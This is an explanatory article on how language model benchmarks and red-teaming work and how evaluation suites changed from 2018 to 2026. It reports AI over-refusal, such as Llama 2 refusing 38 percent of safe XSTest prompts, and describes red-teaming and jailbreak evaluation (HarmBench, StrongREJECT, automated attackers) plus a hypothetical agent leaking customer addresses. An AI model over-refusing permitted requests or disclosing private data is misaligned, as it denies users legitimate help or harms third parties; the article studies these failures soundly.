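# Language model evaluation: how benchmark suites have changed, and how automated tests compare with human red-teaming

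## What benchmarks and red teams do

Language model evaluation is the testing of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns from a very large body of text how to continue the text it is given. Developers have to test a model to find out what it can do, because they do not program its abilities one by one and cannot identify them by reading its code.

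Testers evaluate language models in two main ways. With a benchmark, they give every model the same prepared set of tasks and count the successes. In red-teaming, they search for inputs that make a model fail or do harm. The term comes from computer security, where a red team plays the attacker.

### The parts of a test

A prompt is the input a tester sends to a model. A test item is a single question or problem, consisting of a prompt and a standard for success. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Testers therefore often run each item several times, and each attempt is called a trial.

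A scoring rule turns the responses into a result, and the same system can get very different results under different rules. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a system that succeeds at a task in 75 percent of trials. The chance that it succeeds in all of three trials is about 42 percent. By the same arithmetic, the chance that it succeeds at least once in three is about 98 percent. A business that offers the system to customers needs the lower figure, because it reflects how consistently the system succeeds.

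The judge decides whether a response counts as correct or as a failure. It can be a simple rule, such as a match with an answer key, a person, or a second language model working from a rubric, which is a written list of what a good answer must contain. Anthropic describes the trade-offs. Rules are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they penalize valid answers in an unexpected form. Model judges can grade free text, but their results vary from run to run. Human experts are slow and expensive, but testers check the other judges against them.

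Evaluation software sends the prompts, records the replies, passes them to the judge and adds up the scores. The transcript is the complete record of a trial.

Many tests now involve agents. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a customer database, that works in a loop, taking a step, receiving the result and choosing the next step. The surrounding program that makes this possible is called the scaffold, and any test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together. The test also has to check what the agent did rather than rely on what it says. In an example from Anthropic, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the test checks whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

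### Fixed or searched for, people or machines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which testers run the same way on every model. An evaluation suite is a collection of benchmarks whose results testers report together. In human red-teaming, people search for inputs that make a model fail or cause harm. In automated red-teaming, software does the searching, usually with another language model.

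Evaluations differ in whether the tasks are fixed or testers search for them, and in whether people or machines do the work. All four combinations exist, including benchmarks that rely on human work and red-teaming that is automated.

SWE-bench Verified is an automatically graded benchmark. Each item is a real problem report from a popular Python software project, and the model has to repair the code. The benchmark software then runs the project's own tests. A repair passes only if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still do.

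People can also judge fixed tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 work assignments from 44 occupations. For the 220 assignments that OpenAI published, experts in the relevant occupation compared finished work without being told which came from a model and which from a professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The team also trained a model to do the judging. It agreed with the human experts 66 percent of the time, close to the 71 percent rate at which the experts agreed with one another, but the team still recommends human judges.

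CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, described an example of human red-teaming, the second Generative Red Team event at the DEF CON hacker conference. Participants looked for flaws in a single model. The organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document that sets out how the model and its protections should behave. Participants had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce bad output, so one bad reply was not enough. Human judges worked through the reports all weekend.

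OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model of the same name that OpenAI trained to search for attacks on other models. GPT‑Red sends a prompt, then uses the target's response to write its next attempt. People still define the threat model for each scenario, which here specifies what GPT‑Red can control and what counts as a successful attack.

| | People do the main work | Machines do the main work |
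|---|---|---|
| **Fixed tasks** | GDPval: experts compare finished work | SWE-bench Verified: software runs tests on the repaired code |
| **Search for failures** | Generative Red Team 2: participants probe one model | GPT‑Red: a model composes and revises attacks |

Benchmarks, automated red-teaming and human red-teaming overlap. The DEF CON participants used evaluation software to run their prompts. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes mixed methods in which people write a first set of prompts and a model uses them to generate more. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated approaches blur the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking. A practical way to separate the two is by whether the tester, human or machine, changes the next prompt in response to the last reply. A laboratory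 that saves an attacking model's prompts and sends them unchanged to every new model, with one scoring rule, is running a benchmark, even if it calls the test something else.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Benchmarks and red teams can each examine several properties of a model, and a result about one property can mislead about another.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on philosophy to define a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the prompt was confusing or the model refused. Testers use elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do through better prompts, tools and repeated tries. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,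 advises testers to make these adjustments on one group of items and take the final score from another. Otherwise they may tune the prompts to the test.

A tendency, or propensity, is what a model is inclined to do without being specifically asked. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The model's choice is used to measure its risk aversion on a scale from cautious to reckless. In the experiments, models with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks because their tendencies differed, and the differences were predictable.

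Safeguards are measures developers add to stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Most red-teaming of chatbots is safeguard testing, which means trying to get around these measures.

Persuasion can be used to test a model's capability, tendency or safeguards. A capability test would ask the model to write the most manipulative sales pitch it can. A test of tendency would give it an ordinary sales conversation and check whether it becomes manipulative. To test safeguards, a tester would request a pitch for defrauding pensioners and keep pushing after the model refused. A model could do very well at the first task and still behave well in the other two. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants testers to record whether safeguards were on or off, because a capability score may partly reflect refusals when they are on.

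### Whether a model helps a novice

A red team may get a model to produce dangerous instructions, but this does not show that the instructions would help anybody. The same material may be easy to find online, or the reader may lack the skill to use it. Human uplift studies address this by comparing people who have a model with people who do not, whereas a red-team exercise has no comparison group.

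*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in laboratory biology. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model a virology workflow. They were randomly assigned to use either leading language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet only (76). Four people in the group with models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

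The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that using a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit a modest benefit but do not rule out no benefit. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges), so filtering cannot explain the result. Leading models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks at the time, but high scores on written questions had not led to much practical help for beginners in the lab. The trial tested mid-2025 models with novices who often struggled to get accurate answers from them, so stronger models or more practiced users could produce a different result.

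### Finding a failure and counting failures

Red-teaming and benchmarking differ most in purpose. Red-teaming is good at discovering that a failure exists. Measuring how common the failure is requires a defined set of cases and a consistent way to judge them, which benchmarks are designed to provide.

When evaluators don't yet know what to measure, they first have to discover it. Before OpenAI released its voice model GPT-4o, red-teamers found instances where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice in its replies. A benchmark could have caught this only if someone had anticipated it. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI then used the red-team data to build an evaluation that detects departures from the approved voice.

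Red teams can discover harms, but their discoveries don't measure how common those harms are. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* warns readers not to take specific examples as a metric of how pervasive a harm is. Drawing on their own work at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that when a tester finds a prompt that draws out a harmful reply, the team may not know how often that prompt would do so again, or which other prompts would have the same effect. Even the share of attacks that succeed, which many red teams publish, depends on which attacks they chose and how many tries they allowed.

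Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but safety benchmarks cover only harms that people have already described. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of evaluation, but recommends them as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

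In a pilot study, NIST (2025) tested each application with a short list of fixed prompts, sessions with human red-teamers, and sessions with ordinary users. Annotators' ratings then fed into a risk score from 0 to 10. A meal-planning application scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts and 3.74 with the red-teamers, but a travel application scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts and 3.52 with the red-teamers. These gaps are rough, because the lists held only eight prompts for meals and five for travel, and the annotators' questions differed somewhat between methods. Still, using only one method would have given a different view of each application.

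### One customer-service model, two tests

To illustrate the different uses of benchmarks and red teams, suppose a furniture retailer builds an agent that answers customers, looks up orders and issues refunds.

The retailer's staff first write a benchmark of 500 items: 200 refund requests, 150 delivery problems, 130 product questions and 20 direct requests for another customer's personal details, which the agent should refuse. The scoring rule for a refund item might resemble one that Anthropic outlines, in which software checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, stayed within the refund limit and processed the refund, and a model judges whether the agent explained the decision clearly.

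The agent passes 460 items, or 92 percent. It gets 172 of the 200 refund requests right (86 percent) and refuses all 20 requests for personal details. The staff can now report where the agent is weak and run last month's version on the same items to see which answers changed.

To generalize from these 500 items to other refund requests and delivery problems, the staff need a margin of error. It is about 2.4 percentage points either way if the items are treated as a random sample of similar requests. NIST has worked on better estimates of this uncertainty, using the results of 22 models on three benchmarks. No formula can account for a type of request that the staff never thought to include.

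Next, eight people spend two days trying to make the agent fail. Some have a background in security and others are ordinary shoppers, a mixture that Microsoft recommends. They hold 600 conversations and record 31 failures. Several times the agent gives away another customer's address late in a long exchange, although it had refused every direct request in the benchmark. The benchmark's 500 items were all in English, and a shopper with no hostile intent finds that the agent quotes an old returns policy when she writes in Spanish.

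The red team can report what went wrong, with transcripts, and how serious it would be. It should not use the 31 out of 600 to claim that the agent fails about 5 percent of the time, because the testers chose conversations they hoped would cause trouble and went back to whatever worked.

The staff can better estimate how often the failure recurs by replaying one of the address conversations 100 times. If the agent discloses the address in 38 of the replays, they know the first disclosure was not a one-time accident. The replays don't show how often real customers trigger the failure, so the staff would have to sample real conversations to find out. The sample would need to be large. If the failure occurs once in 2,000 conversations, a random sample of 500 would miss it about 78 percent of the time.

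Finally, the staff write 40 new items, some in Spanish, based on the red team's findings and add them to the benchmark. The enlarged set is a different test, so it needs a new version number, and the old score of 92 percent no longer serves as a baseline. The staff therefore run both versions of the agent again on all 540 items.

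## How evaluation suites changed between 2018 and 2026

Researchers usually revise public benchmarks because models have become too good at the old items. Ruder reports in *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* that machines took more than 15 years to surpass human performance on classic tests of handwriting and speech recognition, but only about a year on GLUE, a suite of language tests from 2018. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that its scores no longer distinguish them. Most new suites since 2018 have either replaced a saturated one or tested something that earlier suites missed.

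### From language exercises to exam questions

Before GLUE, researchers often built a separate program for each language task. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing tasks in one suite to reward systems that could apply general knowledge of language to many tasks. Some tasks came with little training data, which favoured systems that could carry over what they had learned elsewhere. In most of the nine tasks, the system read one or two sentences and chose a label, such as whether two questions meant the same thing. Software checked the labels and averaged the results into a single score.

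Google's model BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE in October 2018. By July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, above the 87.1 of a human comparison group. Several researchers who built GLUE had by then prepared SuperGLUE, which has eight harder tasks and a human score of 89.8. Their best system scored 71.5 on it, but a Microsoft system passed the human score in January 2021. Wei writes in *Successful language model evals* that the two suites saturated so quickly that researchers found it hard to show big gains and stopped using them. A system could beat the human score without understanding language as people do, and Ruder points out that the abilities behind these tests, such as answering questions in general, were still far from solved.

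OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could attempt a new task from a few examples in the prompt without being trained for it, so testers could use questions from any subject. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, and in March 2023 OpenAI reported 86.4 percent for GPT-4.

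Wei attributes the success of benchmarks like MMLU partly to their reporting a single score that is easy to understand. HumanEval, from the same period, is a set of 164 short programming problems that software grades by running the model's code. It showed that a benchmark could accept any working answer instead of one fixed option, and most later coding tests adopted this approach.

### BIG-bench and HELM

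BIG-bench (2022) invited contributions because any short list of exams leaves out most of what people do with language. It grew to 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, on subjects including linguistics, social bias and chess. Larger models performed better, but still poorly compared with human raters. Wei counts BIG-bench among his favourites but calls it a great pain to run, because it had too many subsets and mixed two kinds of scoring that needed different software. Researchers more often used BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 difficult tasks from the suite.

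In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues first listed the situations in which people might use a language model and the qualities that matter there, then chose what to test and stated what was missing. The resulting suite, HELM, is a grid of 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of measurement. Each scenario combines a task, a subject area and a language. The measurements are accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

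Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (2022) tested models on 16 core scenarios and measured up to seven properties on each, covering 98 of the 112 possible combinations. For summaries of news articles, for instance, it measured accuracy, bias, toxicity and efficiency but not calibration, robustness or fairness. Measuring several properties on the same task reveals trade-offs that a separate toxicity test would miss, such as an accurate model that produces more offensive text.

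Before HELM, developers chose their own tests, and the average model had been tested on only 17.9 percent of HELM's core scenarios. Two major models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no test in common. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised the coverage to 96 percent. Wei calls HELM's first version a great effort with "way too many metrics and subsets". The criticism is fair if the aim is a single score, but averaging accuracy with toxicity loses information for a reader choosing a model for a particular purpose. Most of the capability tests that became popular afterwards nevertheless produce a single score.

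### Chatbot Arena's human votes

None of these suites worked well for ordinary conversation, where a question can have many good answers. Chatbot Arena, which researchers from the LMSYS group opened in 2023, has no fixed questions. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

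A statistical model then converts the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. On the usual scale, the probability that model A beats model B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), where A and B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 64 percent of the time. The rating measures preference relative to other models, so it doesn't directly measure how many answers were correct.

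The arena is less exposed to contamination (the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data) because visitors keep supplying new prompts. Ruder, in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, values it for this reason, but warns that voters may respond to formatting, style or humour and that developers can exploit these preferences. Wei also finds it unclear how much style counts relative to correctness. Developers also enter models on the leaderboard selectively, which raises further doubt about what a high rating means.

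### Harder questions for specialists

Other researchers kept using questions with fixed answers but made them much harder. For *GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) had specialists write 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the same field got 65 percent right. Skilled people from other fields got 34 percent, even with more than half an hour per question and full web access. The best system based on GPT-4 got 39 percent. Developers now usually report scores on a 198-question subset, GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 96.0 percent on the subset and that five competing or older models scored between 92.6 and 95.3 percent.

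The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Its 2,500 questions, from nearly 1,000 contributors, cover more than a hundred subjects, and most require a short exact answer. The organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, which helps explain why every model scored below 10 percent at first. In December 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) listed a best developer-reported score of 41.0 percent. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 65.0 percent with tools in OpenAI's comparison, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 57.2 percent. The test conditions also changed, and searching the web or running code makes some of the questions easier.

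FrontierMath raised the difficulty to research level. The research group Epoch AI publishes the benchmark and describes the current version in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Mathematicians wrote and vetted hundreds of new problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours. The model can reason at length and run Python code, and it submits its answer as a short Python function. Software checks the result and awards one point or none.

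When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2 percent of its problems. Epoch AI then added Tier 4, which has 50 even harder problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13 percent on this tier in autumn 2025, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Buntz reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 40.3 percent on the easier Tiers 1 to 3 that December.

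In June 2026 Epoch released a second version after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. GPT-5 Pro scored 20 percent on the corrected Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page that compares models from late 2025. Part of the apparent progress since the earlier run may therefore come from the corrections, although that run also used a different set-up. The corrections cannot account for most of the progress, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0 percent on the same version and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, or 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. Epoch now lists a best score of 100 percent, up from a record of 13 percent about a year earlier.

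### From answers to actions

A model that answers exam questions may still be unable to do a job that takes many steps. SWE-bench (2023) tests models on 2,294 real problem reports from twelve Python projects. At launch the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of them. OpenAI and the original researchers later had software developers screen the items, and in 2024 released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of these. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 80.9 percent by December 2025 in Buntz's table, though audits have since cast doubt on many of the items.

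Researchers have built similar tests for office software, web browsing and laboratory computing. Scores on these tests depend heavily on the scaffold and settings. OpenAI reports 64.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, a test of scientific work at the command line. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists the same model at 68.1 percent on the same version. Leads of only a few points call for caution when the results come from different companies' announcements.

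The evaluation group METR proposed scoring models in human working time, a unit that people can understand without knowing the tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each takes a skilled person, largely by timing people at work. It then fitted a curve for each model that relates the chance of success on a task to the time the task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50 percent.

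Suppose a model completes nearly all tasks that take a person five minutes, half of those that take an hour and almost none of those that take a day. Its time horizon is one hour, though the model may finish a one-hour task in only a few minutes. A manager could not safely give it every one-hour task, since it fails half of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a horizon of about 50 minutes at 50 percent success but only about 15 minutes at 80 percent.

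METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace appears to have increased. By May 2026 Anthropic put the doubling time at four months, according to a summary by the newsletter writer heeki. The method needs tasks long enough for the model to fail, and few of METR's original tasks take people more than a working day. Estimates for stronger models become less certain unless METR can add longer tasks.

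### Paid work and unsolved problems

To address whether anyone would pay for a model's work, which time horizons do not measure, GDPval had experts compare it with professionals' work. At launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons. Less than three months later, GPT-5.2 Thinking reached 70.9 percent, according to an OpenAI figure reported by Buntz. OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra.

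The same article reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. However, Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. The lead could change if those nine tasks were unusually easy or hard.

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, judges software by a professional standard. To build it, Lu, Pan and colleagues (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026) worked with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who decide which changes enter the code. They wrote 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. Some of the criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would reject a change that failed them. A submission that fails any blocker scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score for the criteria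 they meet, including readability and style.

In one task the model has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program behaved correctly, so an ordinary software test would have missed the problem, but the submission failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only part of the message.

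When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 34.3 percent on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest. Cognition soon released version 1.1, in which a run scores zero if the model consulted internet sources that contained the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. In OpenAI's comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5 percent on the 100-task set and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3 percent. OpenAI ran Astra with an added instruction to follow the project's conventions and avoid unrelated changes, similar to one in its own coding product. Adding the instruction is a reasonable form of elicitation, but it makes the two scores harder to compare.

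Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on October 27, 2026, which again grades whether a maintainer would merge the change. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1 percent. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so the lower number does not indicate a decline. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on version 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost per task.

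In mathematics, even the hardest questions with known answers stopped being hard enough. In January 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath* a pilot set of 14 unsolved problems, each of which professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Epoch chose problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a program to check. One requires finding a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. No known method can produce it, but a computer can quickly check a candidate.

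Solving a problem in this set produces new mathematics, but a failure is ambiguous because some of the problems may have no solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that very likely at least 10 percent of the problems are unsolvable, and probably less than 40 percent. Epoch also removes each problem once someone has solved it, so that later models cannot look up the result. It therefore records which problems AI has solved and how significant they were, rather than giving a percentage score.

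Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a version that does produce scores. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. The model gets one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent, and four other models solved none.

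GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 at least once when given larger budgets and repeated attempts. These attempts brought the computing bill to more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch does not count the extra solutions in the score because they did not follow the fixed protocol. The score also underestimates mathematical ability because of the Lean requirement. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

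| Suite | Items | Scoring | Early best score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (2018) | 9 language tasks | Answer key | 80.5 (BERT) | 88.4 (July 2019) |
| MMLU (2020) | 15,908 questions, four options | Answer key | 43.9% (GPT-3) | 86.4% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| GPQA (2023) | 448 science questions, 198 in Diamond | Answer key | 39% (GPT-4, full set) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra, Diamond) |
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | 500 software repairs | Project's own tests | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, 2025) |
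| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | 2,500 questions | Answer key, with a model matching answers | Below 10% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1, with tools) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (2025) | 50 problems, 43 after correction | Program checks answer | 13% (GPT-5 Pro, autumn 2025) | 100% (corrected version) |
| GDPval (2025) | 1,320 work assignments | Experts compare work | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1) | 70.9% (GPT-5.2 Thinking, 2025) |
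| FrontierCode (2026) | 150 code changes | Tests and maintainers' rubric | 34.3% (Claude Opus 4.8, 100 hardest) | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2, version 2.0) |
| FrontierMath Erdős (2026) | 68 unsolved problems | Lean proof checker | 3% (GPT-6 Astra) | None found |

### How the design of tests changed

| | Around 2018 to 2020 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of items | Existing datasets, practice exams | Specialists' own work, open research problems |
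| Answer format | A label or one of four options | A code change, a finished document, a proof |
| Grader | Answer key | Software tests, proof checkers, experts, model judges |
| Length of task for a person | Seconds to minutes | Hours to days, longer for research |
| Access | Mostly public questions | Often private questions or private grading software |

The table describes only where new suites have gone, since older tests remain in use. The changes are connected because longer tasks usually allow more than one good solution, so a fixed answer key no longer works. Wider answer formats require a more elaborate grader, which can itself make mistakes. For FrontierCode, task writers had to submit deliberately bad solutions to see whether the rubric would accept them, and unusual good ones to see whether it would reject them. FrontierMath avoids much of this difficulty by using only problems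 whose answers a program can check, but this leaves out mathematics that consists of building theories or explaining ideas.

Keeping questions secret makes them less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders cannot inspect them for errors, and somebody has to decide who gets to see them. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI owns the set of unsolved problems independently and sells access to the checking programs to anyone, though OpenAI was the only buyer when the full set launched in July 2026. Cognition does not plan to publish the FrontierCode tasks. The Erdős problems can be public because Epoch AI selected questions with no existing solution to copy, but this protection lasts only until someone publishes one.

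### One scale for many tests

Frequent replacement of benchmarks makes it hard to follow progress over several years. GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra have few useful tests in common, since a test suitable for one is far too hard or too easy for the other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to connect tests through models evaluated on more than one of them. Epoch uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

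The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50 percent. The slope (a) determines how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it is steep if all items are about equally hard. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all known scores together.

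A model that has taken two benchmarks links them, so models that took only one or the other can be compared. For example, suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1, and the easy one's difficulty is set at 0. Model A scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is about 2. It scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark, which must therefore have a difficulty of about 2. Model B took only the hard benchmark and scored 73 percent, so its capability is one unit above that difficulty, at about 3. The formula predicts that B would score about 95 percent on the easy benchmark.

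Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get an index value. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Together, these figures imply that the time horizon doubles about every four months, close to the rate Anthropic gave.

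Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports an index score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. In November, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 and found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. By then GPT-6 Astra's score had risen to 169. A model's score can change even when the model doesn't, because Epoch refits all the scores whenever new results arrive, so scores can only be compared reliably within the same edition.

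Small differences in score also mean little. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, which is wider than the gap between the top three models in September. An overall score also doesn't show where a model is strongest. GPT-6 Astra led the general index and Epoch's mathematics index that month, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, by 167 to 164. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in older models. Claude did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken.

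*Messier* (2026) partially checks the ranking using existing records of agents' attempts at individual tasks. It fits a related formula that estimates one ability for each model and one difficulty for each task. The resulting order broadly agreed with Epoch's for 74 models, which suggests that the ranking does not depend only on Epoch's choice of benchmarks. Both collections could still share a bias, for example if developers trained their models specifically to do well on popular tests.

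### Safety suites

Safety tests similarly moved from short texts to agents, but they also require a judgment about what counts as harm, whereas success on a capability test is usually defined by the task. A model can also get a perfect score on many safety tests by refusing everything.

The early suites tested what models wrote when nobody was attacking them. RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) contains about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The model continues each one 25 times, and an automatic classifier scores the continuations for rude or hateful language. Even harmless openings sometimes led to toxic text. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as medical myths. The best model answered 58 percent of them truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models generally did worse,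 probably because they had learned the misconceptions better.

Once developers had trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests, researchers began to test whether an attacker could get around the refusals. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published AdvBench, which has about 500 harmful instructions, along with an automated attack method. Many researchers who used AdvBench counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. This check is quick and takes little computation, but it also counts rambling or useless replies as successful attacks.

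HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) was designed to make results from different attacks comparable. It consists of 510 harmful behaviours: 200 ordinary requests, 100 that depend on an accompanying text, 100 that involve copyrighted material and 110 that include an image. An attack method receives a behaviour and tries to make the target model produce it. A trained classifier judges most of the replies, and a text-matching method detects copied material. The result is an attack success rate, the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved.

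HarmBench uses a fixed list of goals and a fixed judge but lets the attack methods search freely. In a test of 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, no attack worked against every model and no defence stopped every attack. HarmBench also fixes the length of the replies, because this setting alone could change the success rate by up to 30 percent.

StrongREJECT (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the useless replies that AdvBench's list of refusal phrases counted as successful attacks. It has 313 forbidden requests, and a language model uses a rubric to judge how much each reply helps. A refusal scores zero. The judge rates other replies from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing they are, and the average is converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A very specific reply (5) that is hardly convincing (2) scores 0.625, whereas a list of refusal phrases would count it as a full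 success. Souly and colleagues found that some attacks that stopped the model from refusing also made it less competent, so earlier success rates had exaggerated the danger.

XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures the opposite error, refusing safe requests. It contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. One safe prompt is about how to "kill" a computer process, which a badly tuned model may mistake for a question about violence. Meta's Llama 2, run with its original safety instructions, fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts. A developer that reports only a low attack success rate could hide this failure, so the two kinds of test belong together.

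In December 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons released AILuminate, a benchmark meant to give customers a rating they could understand without studying the method. It has more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, privacy and unqualified medical advice. MLCommons keeps the official test prompts secret and offers a separate practice set. Several evaluator models together classify each reply as meeting or breaking the written standard.

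AILuminate grades systems from Poor to Excellent. Most grades compare a system with a reference built from small, freely available models. A system with less than half as many violations as the reference earns Very Good, and one with more than three times as many earns Poor. A grade of Good means a system is roughly as safe as the reference, which is easier to understand than a percentage but may set a low standard. Excellent requires violations in fewer than 0.1 percent of replies, which no system achieved at launch. The prompts in this version were direct requests, so the grade does not measure how well a system resists a determined attacker.

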